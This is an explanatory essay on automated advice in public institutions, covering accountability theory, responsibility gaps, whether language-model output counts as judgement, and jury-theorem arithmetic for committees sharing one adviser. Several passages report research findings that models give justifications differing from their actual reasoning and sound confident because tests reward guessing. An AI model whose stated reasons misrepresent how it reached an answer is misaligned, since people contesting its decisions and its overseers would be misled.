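# Automated advice, accountability and collective decisions in institutions

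## What automated advice is, and what accountability requires

Automated advice is a score, flag, recommendation or text that software produces for a person or body that formally decides. Banks, hospitals and public offices all use it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) notes that public offices adopted it in hiring, education, policing and bail on the promise of efficient, cheap or "neutral" solutions. By 2024, about 67 percent of OECD countries were using AI to improve public services and 30 percent were using it in policy-making, according to OECD figures cited in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026). Critics fear that institutions treat such output as if someone had weighed the case when nobody has. Others expect more consistent decisions and a better record of how officials reached them.

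### Advice and decision

In an invented example, a woman applies to her city for a hardship payment. One program finds that her income is within the legal limit. A second program compares her application with several years of old claims and gives it a risk score of 81 out of 100, which appears in red on the caseworker's screen. The caseworker sends the claim to a committee of three. A language model (a system trained on text to produce text in response to a prompt) condenses her forty-page file to a single page for the committee, ending with the remark that her declared income "appears inconsistent". The committee spends four minutes on the page and refuses the payment, and the woman writes to ask why.

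The score and the summary are advice, and the refusal is the decision. Only the committee's vote changes what the city owes her, and the three people who cast it could have voted otherwise. This distinction is clear on paper, but in an office where every red score ends in a refusal, the vote adds little beyond formal approval. Whether a human formally decides is therefore a poor guide to how much the software matters. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) similarly argues that software that only calculates risk scores in criminal justice may deserve more attention than fully automatic translation of company news for a financial newspaper.

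The claimant hoped for judgement, which means weighing a particular case on reasons that others can ask the judge to defend. She could also expect deliberation from a committee, in which people exchange and test reasons before they decide together. The one-page summary has the form of a judgement. Output in that form is simulated judgement, whatever process produced it. Philosophers dispute whether that process ever amounts to judging.

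### What each adviser can offer as a reason

The income check is a fixed-rule program, which applies conditions that somebody wrote down. The rule and the applicant's income together explain its result. The limit is 1,400 a month, and she earns 1,310. She can use a payslip to dispute the income figure, or challenge the limit with the council that adopted it. Programmers can mistranslate a law into code, but a lawyer can check the code against the law.

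A statistical score rests on a weaker kind of reason, which is that a claim resembles past claims. Suppose that past claims listing two employers in one month were wrong more often than others. That is true of the group, but this claimant lists two employers because one firm took over another in March. A caseworker can telephone the employer to check, but if the model has no field for a takeover, even a letter from the new owner cannot change her score. The Blog of the APA (2023), discussing automated loan decisions, notes that a computer can process only the data it is equipped to receive. The score may also depend partly on chance. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers who train the same model on the same data in a different order can end up with models that behave differently in practice. A full explanation of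 a score of 81 might therefore include the order of the training data, which nobody would give as a reason for refusing a hardship payment.

A language model can process the letter about the takeover, although nobody built a field for it. It can also produce a paragraph of reasons on request, which makes it look like the most accountable of these advisers. But that paragraph is itself another output, and although it reads like a report of what led to the words "appears inconsistent", it may not be one. If the committee asks why the summary left out the employer's letter, the model will give a plausible explanation, and it may give a different one if the question is worded differently.

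### Accountability as a relation

Responsibility means being the person or body to whom a decision and its results are properly attributed, while accountability is a relation between two parties. Most writing on algorithms takes its definition of that relation from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens. He wanted a test for whether European Union bodies were accountable to anyone, but found the word too vague to use because people applied it to transparency, efficiency and good behaviour in general. Under his narrow definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, the relation is not accountability in his sense. Publishing a model's source code, for instance, is transparency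 rather than accountability, because it helps a forum but does not create one.

The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. In the invented case, the caseworker, the committee and the city all qualify, but the software does not because no consequence can matter to it. The manager who decided that scores above 80 would appear in red and the company that sold the model also shaped the refusal, but they may never have to explain their part to anyone.

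A forum is the court, parliament, inspectorate, regulator, board or public to which an actor must answer. Bovens sorts forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. They apply different criteria and often reach different verdicts on the same conduct, which he calls the problem of many eyes. The claimant is barely a forum on her own, because she can ask questions but needs a court or an ombudsman to compel a reply and make consequences possible. Automated advice can weaken a forum by putting part of the decision beyond its scrutiny. *Towards Accountability* concludes that answerability exists only formally when the public can demand answers from the official but not from the developer whose goals shaped the software.

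The duty to explain and justify can fail even when everybody is honest. *Towards Accountability* describes a hypothetical personnel officer who ranks applicants with software that reads their CVs. Management encourages her to use it, she has little time, and nobody has told her that it is unreliable for this post. When someone asks for her reasons, she says truthfully that relying on the software seemed the fairest and most accurate thing she could do. No reasonable questioner should be satisfied with that answer, and punishing her for poor judgement would not supply the missing justification.

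Questioning a decision requires information about how it was made. Vendors sometimes refuse independent auditors access on grounds of trade secrecy, as Cooper and colleagues report, and an office that overwrites old versions of a model cannot reconstruct last year's score. Software can also help provide this information. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems, observes that any record-keeping can support accountability if the records help an actor give an account to a forum. Goldsmith and Yang expect AI to make officials' decisions more traceable, but their argument is conceptual, with illustrative cases, and one of the studies they cite is evidence against it. In that study, a Dutch system for monitoring subsidies recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used. A log of the committee's vote would similarly show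 the refusal and the time, but not whether anyone had opened the file.

The forum must choose a standard before it can pass judgement. A court asks whether the refusal of a particular claim was justified, and evidence that the score is usually right does not show that it was.

The consequences can be fines, dismissal or a veto, but also a ruined reputation or the discomfort of explaining oneself before television cameras. Bovens requires only that they be possible. That possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information, and it depends on the forum having found the right actor.

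### Many hands

Finding the right actor to hold accountable was difficult long before computers gave advice. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or blaming everyone equally, distorts the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging individuals by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly and knowingly.

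Accountability depends mostly on rejecting bad excuses, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the common ones. If "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" were a valid excuse, it would excuse everyone involved. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient actions. All three committee members voted to refuse, so each can say that a single vote changed nothing. But if one of them had voted the other way, each of the other two votes would have been decisive. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. A committee that has never asked how often the score is wrong therefore has a weak defence. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually had a few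 unpleasant options, and they are still answerable for choosing among them.

Thompson concedes that this has a limit, because the harm from a large failure can exceed the sum of the blame assigned to individuals. He proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design, including watching for structural faults and correcting them. They should be independent and well informed, but he admits that these aims conflict because the best information comes from friends inside the organisation.

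Writers on AI often speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. This is a stronger claim than the problem of many hands, where responsible people may exist but are hard to identify. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that people conclude too quickly that responsibility is missing "in principle", and blame the method used to reach that conclusion. Their caution seems right for automated advice, since someone who searched badly would also conclude that nobody was responsible.

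In practice, forums can get around the problem by holding to account the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person according to their contribution. Bovens considers judging each person by their contribution the most morally adequate option. Courts often prefer to hold the organisation to account, because they can then deal with the outcome without working out which official did what.

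### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability when computers are involved. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, updates these barriers for systems that learn from data.

The first barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands": when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who is responsible for a harm. Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose the data, others select and tune the model, others monitor it in use, and all of them may build on components from outside companies. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through this chain as a solvable technical problem.

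The next barrier to accountability is the practice of blaming "bugs". Programmers describe errors as a natural hazard of software, which implies that nobody is at fault. Learning systems make this excuse more plausible because some error is inherent in statistical prediction. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94 percent accurate both in testing and in the clinic. When it misses a tumour, its developers can truthfully say they expected errors at that rate, but the patient still doesn't know who decided that the rate was good enough.

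Nissenbaum's third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Once people have blamed an error on "the system", they stop looking for the human part in it. She compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet is a cause without intentions. By contrast, Snapper, writing on medical decision support, argued that attributing some responsibility to computers would benefit society by encouraging their use. Manufacturers of robots and self-driving systems, however, have blamed the human in the loop for accidents. Researchers say a person is in a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system over which they had little control. The invented caseworker, with a red number on the screen and a queue of claims, could be in this position.

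The last item on the list is ownership without liability. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim liability for the damage they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that liability and responsibility are easy to confuse. Liable parties compensate victims, whereas accountable parties answer for what they did. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which makes a firm pay without proof of fault, for some harms that many people contribute to. Under strict liability, the claimant could be compensated without ever learning why the committee refused her.

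### Three claims

The general worry about automated advice contains three claims, any of which can be true without the others. The first is that deliberation gets worse because the committee reads the summary instead of the file and argues less. The second is that it becomes unclear who is responsible for a decision. The third is that accountability fails because no forum can get an explanation and act on it.

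A committee could approve the summary without discussion, sign its names, and later lose in court. Only deliberation is missing in that case. The committee could also debate the claim carefully but keep no record, in a city with no right of appeal. And a court can hold the city accountable as a body without settling which person was responsible.

The claims do not imply that decisions become less accurate. *Towards Accountability* describes a company whose software quietly follows better principles than the ones the government ordered. The community ends up better off, but the arrangement is still a benign technocracy because the people who set the principles do not answer to voters. The claims also do not imply that offices without software did well. Bovens described the ordinary conduct of organisations, without algorithms, as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

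Different claims need different kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can establish what responsibility requires and whether a responsibility gap is possible, but not how often one occurs. Mathematics can show how a group would be affected by correlated error, the tendency of several deciders or systems to be wrong on the same cases. Observation is needed to determine whether real committees fit the mathematical assumptions.

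Experiments are the best way to show that advice changes behaviour. They can detect automation bias, which is following automated advice despite contrary evidence or without looking for any, and selective adherence, which is following the advice only when it fits what one already believes. Their weakness is that participants usually make decisions about strangers described on paper, and will never have to answer to an ombudsman for them.

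Records of deployed systems cover decisions with real stakes, but they are hard to interpret. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human decision differs from the automated advice. An override rate of 2 percent could mean that caseworkers defer to the score or that the score is nearly always right, and finding out which requires a separate check of the cases.

Official inquiries can compel documents and testimony, so they come closest to showing who knew what. But they examine disasters, so they can't show how common failure is. Some also avoid naming anyone, so an inquiry that names nobody is weak evidence that nobody was responsible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, said its aim was not to assign individual blame, a choice Thompson criticises.

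Many laws now require human oversight, meaning a person must review an automated output and be able to change it. Tests of such rules can show whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who catches an error protects the claimant from a wrong score, but the claimant still needs someone who is obliged to answer her if she writes.

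## Arguments over whether simulated judgement can stand in for judgement

The case against letting software replace human judgement is much older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning typed sentences back into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which draws on a human life with a body, needs and a history among other people. He accepted that a computer might reach correct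 verdicts, but argued that it would always do so on a basis no human being should accept.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), with machine learning in mind. He called what computers do reckoning, which is calculation over data, often far beyond human ability. He defined judgement as deliberate thought that is accountable to the world and rests on ethical commitment. Someone who judges a benefit claim knows that the file only describes the applicant, and cares which to believe when the two conflict. A system that reckons has no stake in whether its picture of the applicant is true. Smith argued that present machines do not judge, though he did not rule out that future ones could, and that people should give them only the work for which reckoning is enough.

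### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this line of thought to language models. Their argument has four premises:

1. To judge is to form a belief about a case, test it against evidence and stay ready to revise it.
2. A language model only continues text, and has no mechanism for doing any of this.
3. Larger models, document retrieval and similar additions make the text more convincing without supplying the mechanism.
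4. People who receive a fluent, finished answer tend to skip the evaluation themselves.

Some critics argue that when a simulated judgement settles a case, nobody has judged the case. They call this condition epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and the reader feels that they know the answer without having done the work. They add that the harm persists even when the answers are accurate.

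An accurate answer can still do harm. Suppose the one-page summary in the hardship case was right that the declared income was inconsistent. The committee then refused the claim correctly, but it could not have told this summary from a wrong one, and it will give the next claim the same four minutes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this kind of habit when they write that a correct answer can train institutions to treat fluent text as a substitute for warranted belief. They think the problem is most serious in fields such as medicine, law and public policy, where competence includes being able to justify an answer.

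Older psychology gives the premise about readers some support. People take fluency and confidence as signs of truth, and mock jurors find confident witnesses more credible. Readers also have trouble telling who wrote a justification. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants guessed whether a person or a language model had justified a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time. Whether officials defer to such text is a question for experiments on automation bias.

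If a junior colleague had written the summary instead of a model, the committee would still have skipped the evaluation. The complaint that the committee did not do its job is therefore about its habits, whoever wrote the summary. But the colleague would have judged the file, and the committee could have called her in. Only the further complaint, that no one judged the file, depends on the claim that models lack something essential to judgement.

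To support that claim, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare humans and machines at seven stages, from taking in a situation, through experience, motives and causal reasoning, to monitoring one's own errors and weighing values. They also describe formally how a model produces text. Given the text so far, w₁ … wₜ, the model assigns a probability P(w | w₁ … wₜ) to every possible next word or word fragment w, and the program draws one of them. An answer is therefore a random walk through a graph of words, and the procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones.

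A language model can be correctly described as assigning a probability to each next word given the words before it, but this doesn't settle whether it can exercise judgement. A caseworker typing a report could be described the same way. The description doesn't specify how the probabilities are computed. To continue "her income is below the limit, so" correctly across thousands of files, a model may have to represent incomes and limits in some form, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

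### An experiment with news sites

Two months earlier, Quattrociocchi had co-written the main experimental study behind the idea of epistemia. That study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), compared six language models with expert ratings and with human volunteers on one task, judging whether news outlets are reliable. News was chosen for convenience, because two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, already publish expert ratings. The models often matched the experts. Loru, Nudo and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on statistical expectations and associations between words, whereas an expert would apply standards to a context.

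*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, reports that the six models received the text of 2,286 English-language homepages without any definition of reliability. They agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32 percent of the reliable sites and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. The models were less accurate on reliable right-leaning outlets than on reliable outlets of the centre or left. The keywords they gave to justify bad ratings included "conspiracy" and the names of politicians. The experimenters also measured performance with the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and reaches 1 for a perfect result. When they replaced the homepage text with just the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79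 to 0.77.

The last result is good evidence that the models drew on remembered reputation. It is weaker evidence that they did not judge, because an editor shown only the address of a famous newspaper would also have an opinion of it. The keywords, like any reasons a model gives on request, show even less about how the models reached their answers.

For the comparison with people, fifty volunteers in a laboratory in Rome each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and rated six Italian sites from a set of 31, reading up to two articles per site. A chain of programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. It caught every unreliable site but rejected about 80 percent of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable. The volunteers' ratings were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. Both the volunteers and the models put factual accuracy first. After that, the models gave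 weight to whether a site discloses its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers relied on tone and style. The volunteers were therefore more likely than the models to have mistaken form for reliability in this part of the experiment. Loru and colleagues nevertheless say the volunteers probably used "deliberative reasoning", which the experiment did not measure.

The claims also became weaker before publication. The earlier version states that word associations "replace contextual reasoning", while in the published abstract Loru and colleagues claim only that they "could influence" the ratings. Sapienza University's public summary, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, returned to the stronger wording and said that the models do not read content as a person would. The experiment supports the cautious version, and it tested models that their makers have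 since replaced.

### Can a model monitor and defend its answers?

The most testable of the seven contrasts concerns metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The evidence suggests that Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far in claiming that language models "lack metacognition entirely" and that a model's "I'm not sure" reflects no signal of confidence.

Part of the argument concerns calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could be trained to predict which questions they would answer correctly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a mechanism in one of its models that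 makes the model decline to answer by default. Activity associated with familiar names switches this mechanism off. When the researchers artificially altered that activity, the model invented facts about a person who did not exist. This suggests that the model contained something like a signal for "known" and "unknown", and that some invented answers came from errors in that signal.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey went further by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept in about a fifth of the trials. This is far from reliable self-knowledge, but a system with no access to its own states should not be able to do this at all. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), attribute much of the false confidence to tests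 that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, which developers can change. Much of this research comes from companies studying their own products, and none of it shows that a model cares about being wrong, which was Smith's point.

The evidence counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' description of the machine but does not bear on the committee's four minutes. It matters less to the larger argument than one might expect, because they also hold that epistemia would persist even if a model's outputs were calibrated.

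Two of their other examples of weak points, irony and the tracking of other people's beliefs, have the same problem. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a comparison of three models with 1,907 people, in which GPT-4 did at least as well as people on irony, equalled them on false beliefs, and fell short only on recognising a faux pas. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can rightly reply that getting the same results as people does not prove that a model uses the same process. By the same reasoning, a model's mistakes about irony do not prove that it lacks that process.

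They also write that a model can defend a judgement only by generating more plausible text. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested how well models do this. Nine models gave verdicts on up to 200 moral dilemmas each. Another model identified the type of argument in each response, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and put to the original model the critical questions that argumentation theory attaches to that type. Two models then scored the answers for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence failed on at least one criterion in 18.2 percent of the scored cases, and two of the nine models accounted for most of these failures. Most failures occurred because the model had hedged its claim, and few because it had contradicted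 itself.

This counts against the idea that a model's argument fails as soon as someone questions its steps. It is not independent proof of good reasoning, because both scorers were among the nine language models being tested, although people settled their disagreements. Eight of the models exposed some form of the reasoning text that preceded the verdict, or a summary of it. On 20 to 42 percent of the dilemmas, depending on the model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning. The justification was also easier to fault. An applicant who contests a refusal letter drafted this way may be contesting an argument that had no part in the refusal.

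A model's verdict can depend on how a conflict is described and how the request is formatted. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and rewrote them without changing the conflict. Small edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts of four models, about what repetition alone would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Changing the format of the request had an even larger effect, and two structured versions of the instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time. The hardship claimant's summary might therefore depend on whether the model worked from her own letter or the caseworker's notes. The city could use one format for everyone, which would treat applicants alike but would not show that the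 format gives the right answers.

### Formulas against experts

The argument so far has compared software with judgement at its best, but the psychologist Paul Meehl examined the judgement that institutions actually had. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which simple formulas and clinicians or other professionals predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, and human experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

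These formulas predicted well without holding beliefs or caring about anything, so judgement in Smith's sense is not necessary for good prediction. This is a serious problem for anyone who opposes automated advice on grounds of accuracy. Meehl also described an exception, in which a formula predicts with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The employer's takeover in the hardship case is the same kind of fact as the broken leg. Meehl and his colleagues later added that experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

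Institutions can draw only limited conclusions from these findings, for two reasons. The comparisons require an outcome that someone can later check, such as a relapse or a grade, and there is no such outcome for whether a refusal was fair. The findings also concern fixed formulas tested on known outcomes. A language model that writes a different summary when its instructions change needs its own tests before institutions can trust it as much.

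Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein defend algorithms on another ground in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). People often do not know why they decided as they did, and they may lie about it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the data, see which outcome its designers told it to predict, and rerun a case with one fact changed. The authors add that this depends on laws requiring organisations to keep the records and open them to inspection.

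Some of the evidence against language models also supports the case for using them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva obtained 129,156 model verdicts on rewritten stories, and no human caseworker could judge a dozen versions of the same story without remembering the earlier ones. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports on a study in which models rated identical texts differently according to the stated author, with a strong bias against Chinese authorship. Once researchers have found such a bias, an office can run the evaluation with and without the author's name, whereas human prejudice is harder to isolate and remove.

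But the audit needs access to a model's reasoning, and Henselmans and colleagues could not score GPT-5.4's because the provider returns it only in encrypted form. An audit also describes a pattern across many cases without reopening any of them.

### What an institution has to do for itself

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, an essay for the blog Balkinization, that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of their duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions. He thinks AI can make that duty harder to satisfy, and cites the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which officials reviewed flagged claims with no information about why the system had flagged them. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) argues that demanding reasons for automated decisions is not enough once chatbots can simulate reasoning. If reasons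 were all that was required, a city could comply by having a model attach a paragraph to every refusal.

This argument does not depend on a theory of what machines are. Suppose the city sent its files to a human consultant of excellent judgement, who returned verdicts and refused all questions. Somebody would have judged each claim, so the complaint about epistemia would lose its main premise. Cofone's complaint would stand, because the city still could not defend the decision. It would also stand if engineers built a machine that judged in Smith's full sense, because a public body must give its own reasons for a decision, however good the judgement it relied on.

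*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues more broadly that current AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from each other, and are therefore "a death sentence for civic institutions". It defines institutions as the shared norms and roles of a field such as law or medicine, which particular organisations put into practice. Paul Horwitz's review in the online journal Jotwell, *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons* (2026), explains the reasoning. Institutions pass on know-how slowly, from one generation of staff to the next, and staff no longer learn from tasks handed to software. Hierarchies contain points where people stop, disagree and sometimes refuse, and using AI to bypass these points removes the chance to change course. People who deal mostly with personalised software also lose the habit of accepting roles and rules.

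The charge about decision-making comes closest to being about deliberation. If the three committee members had each read the file, one of them might have noticed the letter from the new employer and made the others argue about it. A shared summary that omits the letter gives them no occasion to do so. But this is a prediction based on the technology's design, and a city could ask its committee to read the file before the summary. The loss of expertise also results from what staff stop doing, and it would occur equally if the consultant did the work.

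Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded by asking what AI is being compared to. He objects that Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they ought to work while conceding that real ones have long been fragile. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect AI assistance and none. Perlman disclosed that the language model Claude had helped to draft his text and that nearly all the points were his own. A reader can still hold him to every sentence, since he signed the text and can defend it. Horwitz finds Perlman's question fair but somewhat beside the point. He reads Perlman as arguing from costs and benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution against an irreversible loss. He also observes that respect for roles and hierarchy was weakening well before language models, so it is hard to say how much of the damage AI would cause.

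Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, propose treating AI as part of a bureaucracy's structure, like a hierarchy or a documented procedure, rather than as an official. Such a structure has no moral agency of its own, but it changes what people can do and what they can answer for. They argue that AI is not simply a tool, because its operators cannot fully understand it. They also deny that it is a moral agent, because nobody can guarantee that a digital system would mind punishment or even remain the same individual over time.

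Three requirements follow. Every decision that AI affects must have clear and just lines of human accountability, people must be able to verify the AI's outputs in context, and an office should not introduce AI where it would damage the office's legitimacy or its long-term care for the public. The comparison with procedure is useful because officials already know that a form can decide cases badly and that somebody is answerable for the form. The comparison is weaker on verification, because an official can read a procedure in full before adopting it but can only sample what a language model will do. The scheme is a design proposal, and its value depends on whether officials can in practice check the outputs they receive.

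### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with some machines no arrangement of this kind would be enough. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can understand and control its behaviour. The maker of a conventional program can, in principle, do both. A learning machine forms its own rules from data and may keep changing them in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Blaming them would be unjust because they lacked control, and blaming the machine would make no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

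The argument rests on a real property of the technology, but it applies to fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. Many scoring systems and language models do not change between versions, and an office decides when to install a new version. Responsibility also does not usually require control over a single output. A city that buys a risk score with a known error rate has foreseen wrong refusals, which is enough for responsibility by Thompson's standard. Matthias's argument still applies to harm of a kind that nobody could have expected, from a system that somebody had good reason to use.

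Daniel Tigard denies even that remainder in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks people see a gap only if they treat responsibility as one fixed thing, when it is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of entity, including machines. In practice people attribute actions, ask for reasons and impose sanctions, and where one response is out of place another may fit. His argument works better for the people around the machine than for the machine itself, because an engineer can correct or withdraw a model without holding it to account in Bovens's sense.

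John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can exist and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some are welcome. Some choices sacrifice something important whichever option is taken, and the person who makes them carries guilt and blame for an outcome that no one could have made good. Handing such a choice to a machine might spare people that burden. One example could be deciding who gets a ventilator when a hospital has too few. But the hospital could excuse the doctor and still owe the family an account of the rule the machine followed and who approved it. If the hospital refused to give one, it would be responsible for that refusal, even if the machine's behaviour was unpredictable.

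## The mathematics of a group that shares one adviser

Institutions often give difficult decisions to several people so that members can outvote each other's mistakes. This works only if the members are wrong about different cases. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the arithmetic in 1785, which also shows what happens when a whole group consults the same software.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

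Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and a group of n people decides it by majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that every member is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent. Independence means that learning one member is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, for odd n, the probability that the majority is right increases with n and approaches 1.

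The chance that exactly k of the n members are right is C(n,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding up this expression for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. If p is 0.7, the result is 78.4 percent for three members, 83.7 percent for five and 90.1 percent for nine.

Independence is the assumption that institutions break most easily. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain that a secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because members who never speak to each other still read the same evidence. A misleading document makes all of them more likely to be wrong at once. The one-page summary in the hardship case is a shared influence of this kind.

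### Nine members and one adviser

Suppose the hardship committee has nine members, each right with probability 0.7, and its software is right with probability 0.8. The software is then more accurate on these claims than any single member. The table shows, in percent, how often a given number of members would be right at three levels of individual accuracy.

| Members who are right | Each right with probability 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
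|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.04 | 23.16 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 15.56 | 36.79 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 26.68 | 25.97 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 26.68 | 10.69 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 17.15 | 2.83 | 11.81 |
| Majority right (5 to 9) | 90.12 | 99.44 | 17.17 |
| 4 | 7.35 | 0.50 | 21.94 |

If the nine members ignore the software and vote independently, the majority is right 90.1 percent of the time. If they all copy the software, the majority is right only when the software is, which is 80 percent of the time. Copying therefore lowers the committee's accuracy by about ten percentage points, even though the software is more accurate than any single member.

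Suppose each member copies the software with probability one half and otherwise votes on his or her own view. When the software is right, a member is right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. When it is wrong, that probability falls to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The table gives the majority's accuracy in each case. Since the software is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9944 + 0.2 × 0.1717 = 0.830.

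Each member is now right 75 percent of the time instead of 70. An office that tested its staff one at a time would correctly conclude that the software had improved their judgement, but it would miss the damage to the committee. Nine independent people with 75 percent accuracy would reach 95.1 percent as a group. The committee falls twelve points short of that because its members' errors now coincide.

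Statisticians call this copying pattern the "opinion leader" model, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates it to standard measures of correlation. In this example, the correlation between any two members being right is only about 0.21. A common formula for the number of independent votes a group is worth is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the size of the group and r is the average correlation. It gives 3.3 for this committee of nine.

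Adding members would not solve the problem. When the software is wrong, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger committee is more likely to reach the wrong answer, and its accuracy approaches the software's 80 percent as it grows. A very large committee could correct the software's errors only if its members copied less than two sevenths of the time, because each member would then still be more likely to be right than wrong when the software was wrong. A little copying even helps the committee of nine, because it makes each member more accurate while leaving most errors separate. The group is right 90.6 percent of the time if members copy in one case out of ten, but 89.6 percent if they copy in one case out of five.

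A better rule is for all nine members to vote before they see the advice, and then to count the software as one more voter. If both answers are equally likely at the start, and the voters' errors are independent, a vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by p/(1 − p). That factor is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for a member and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the software. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should be weighted by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 0.847 for a member and 1.386 for the software, so the software's vote counts as much as 1.64 members' votes.

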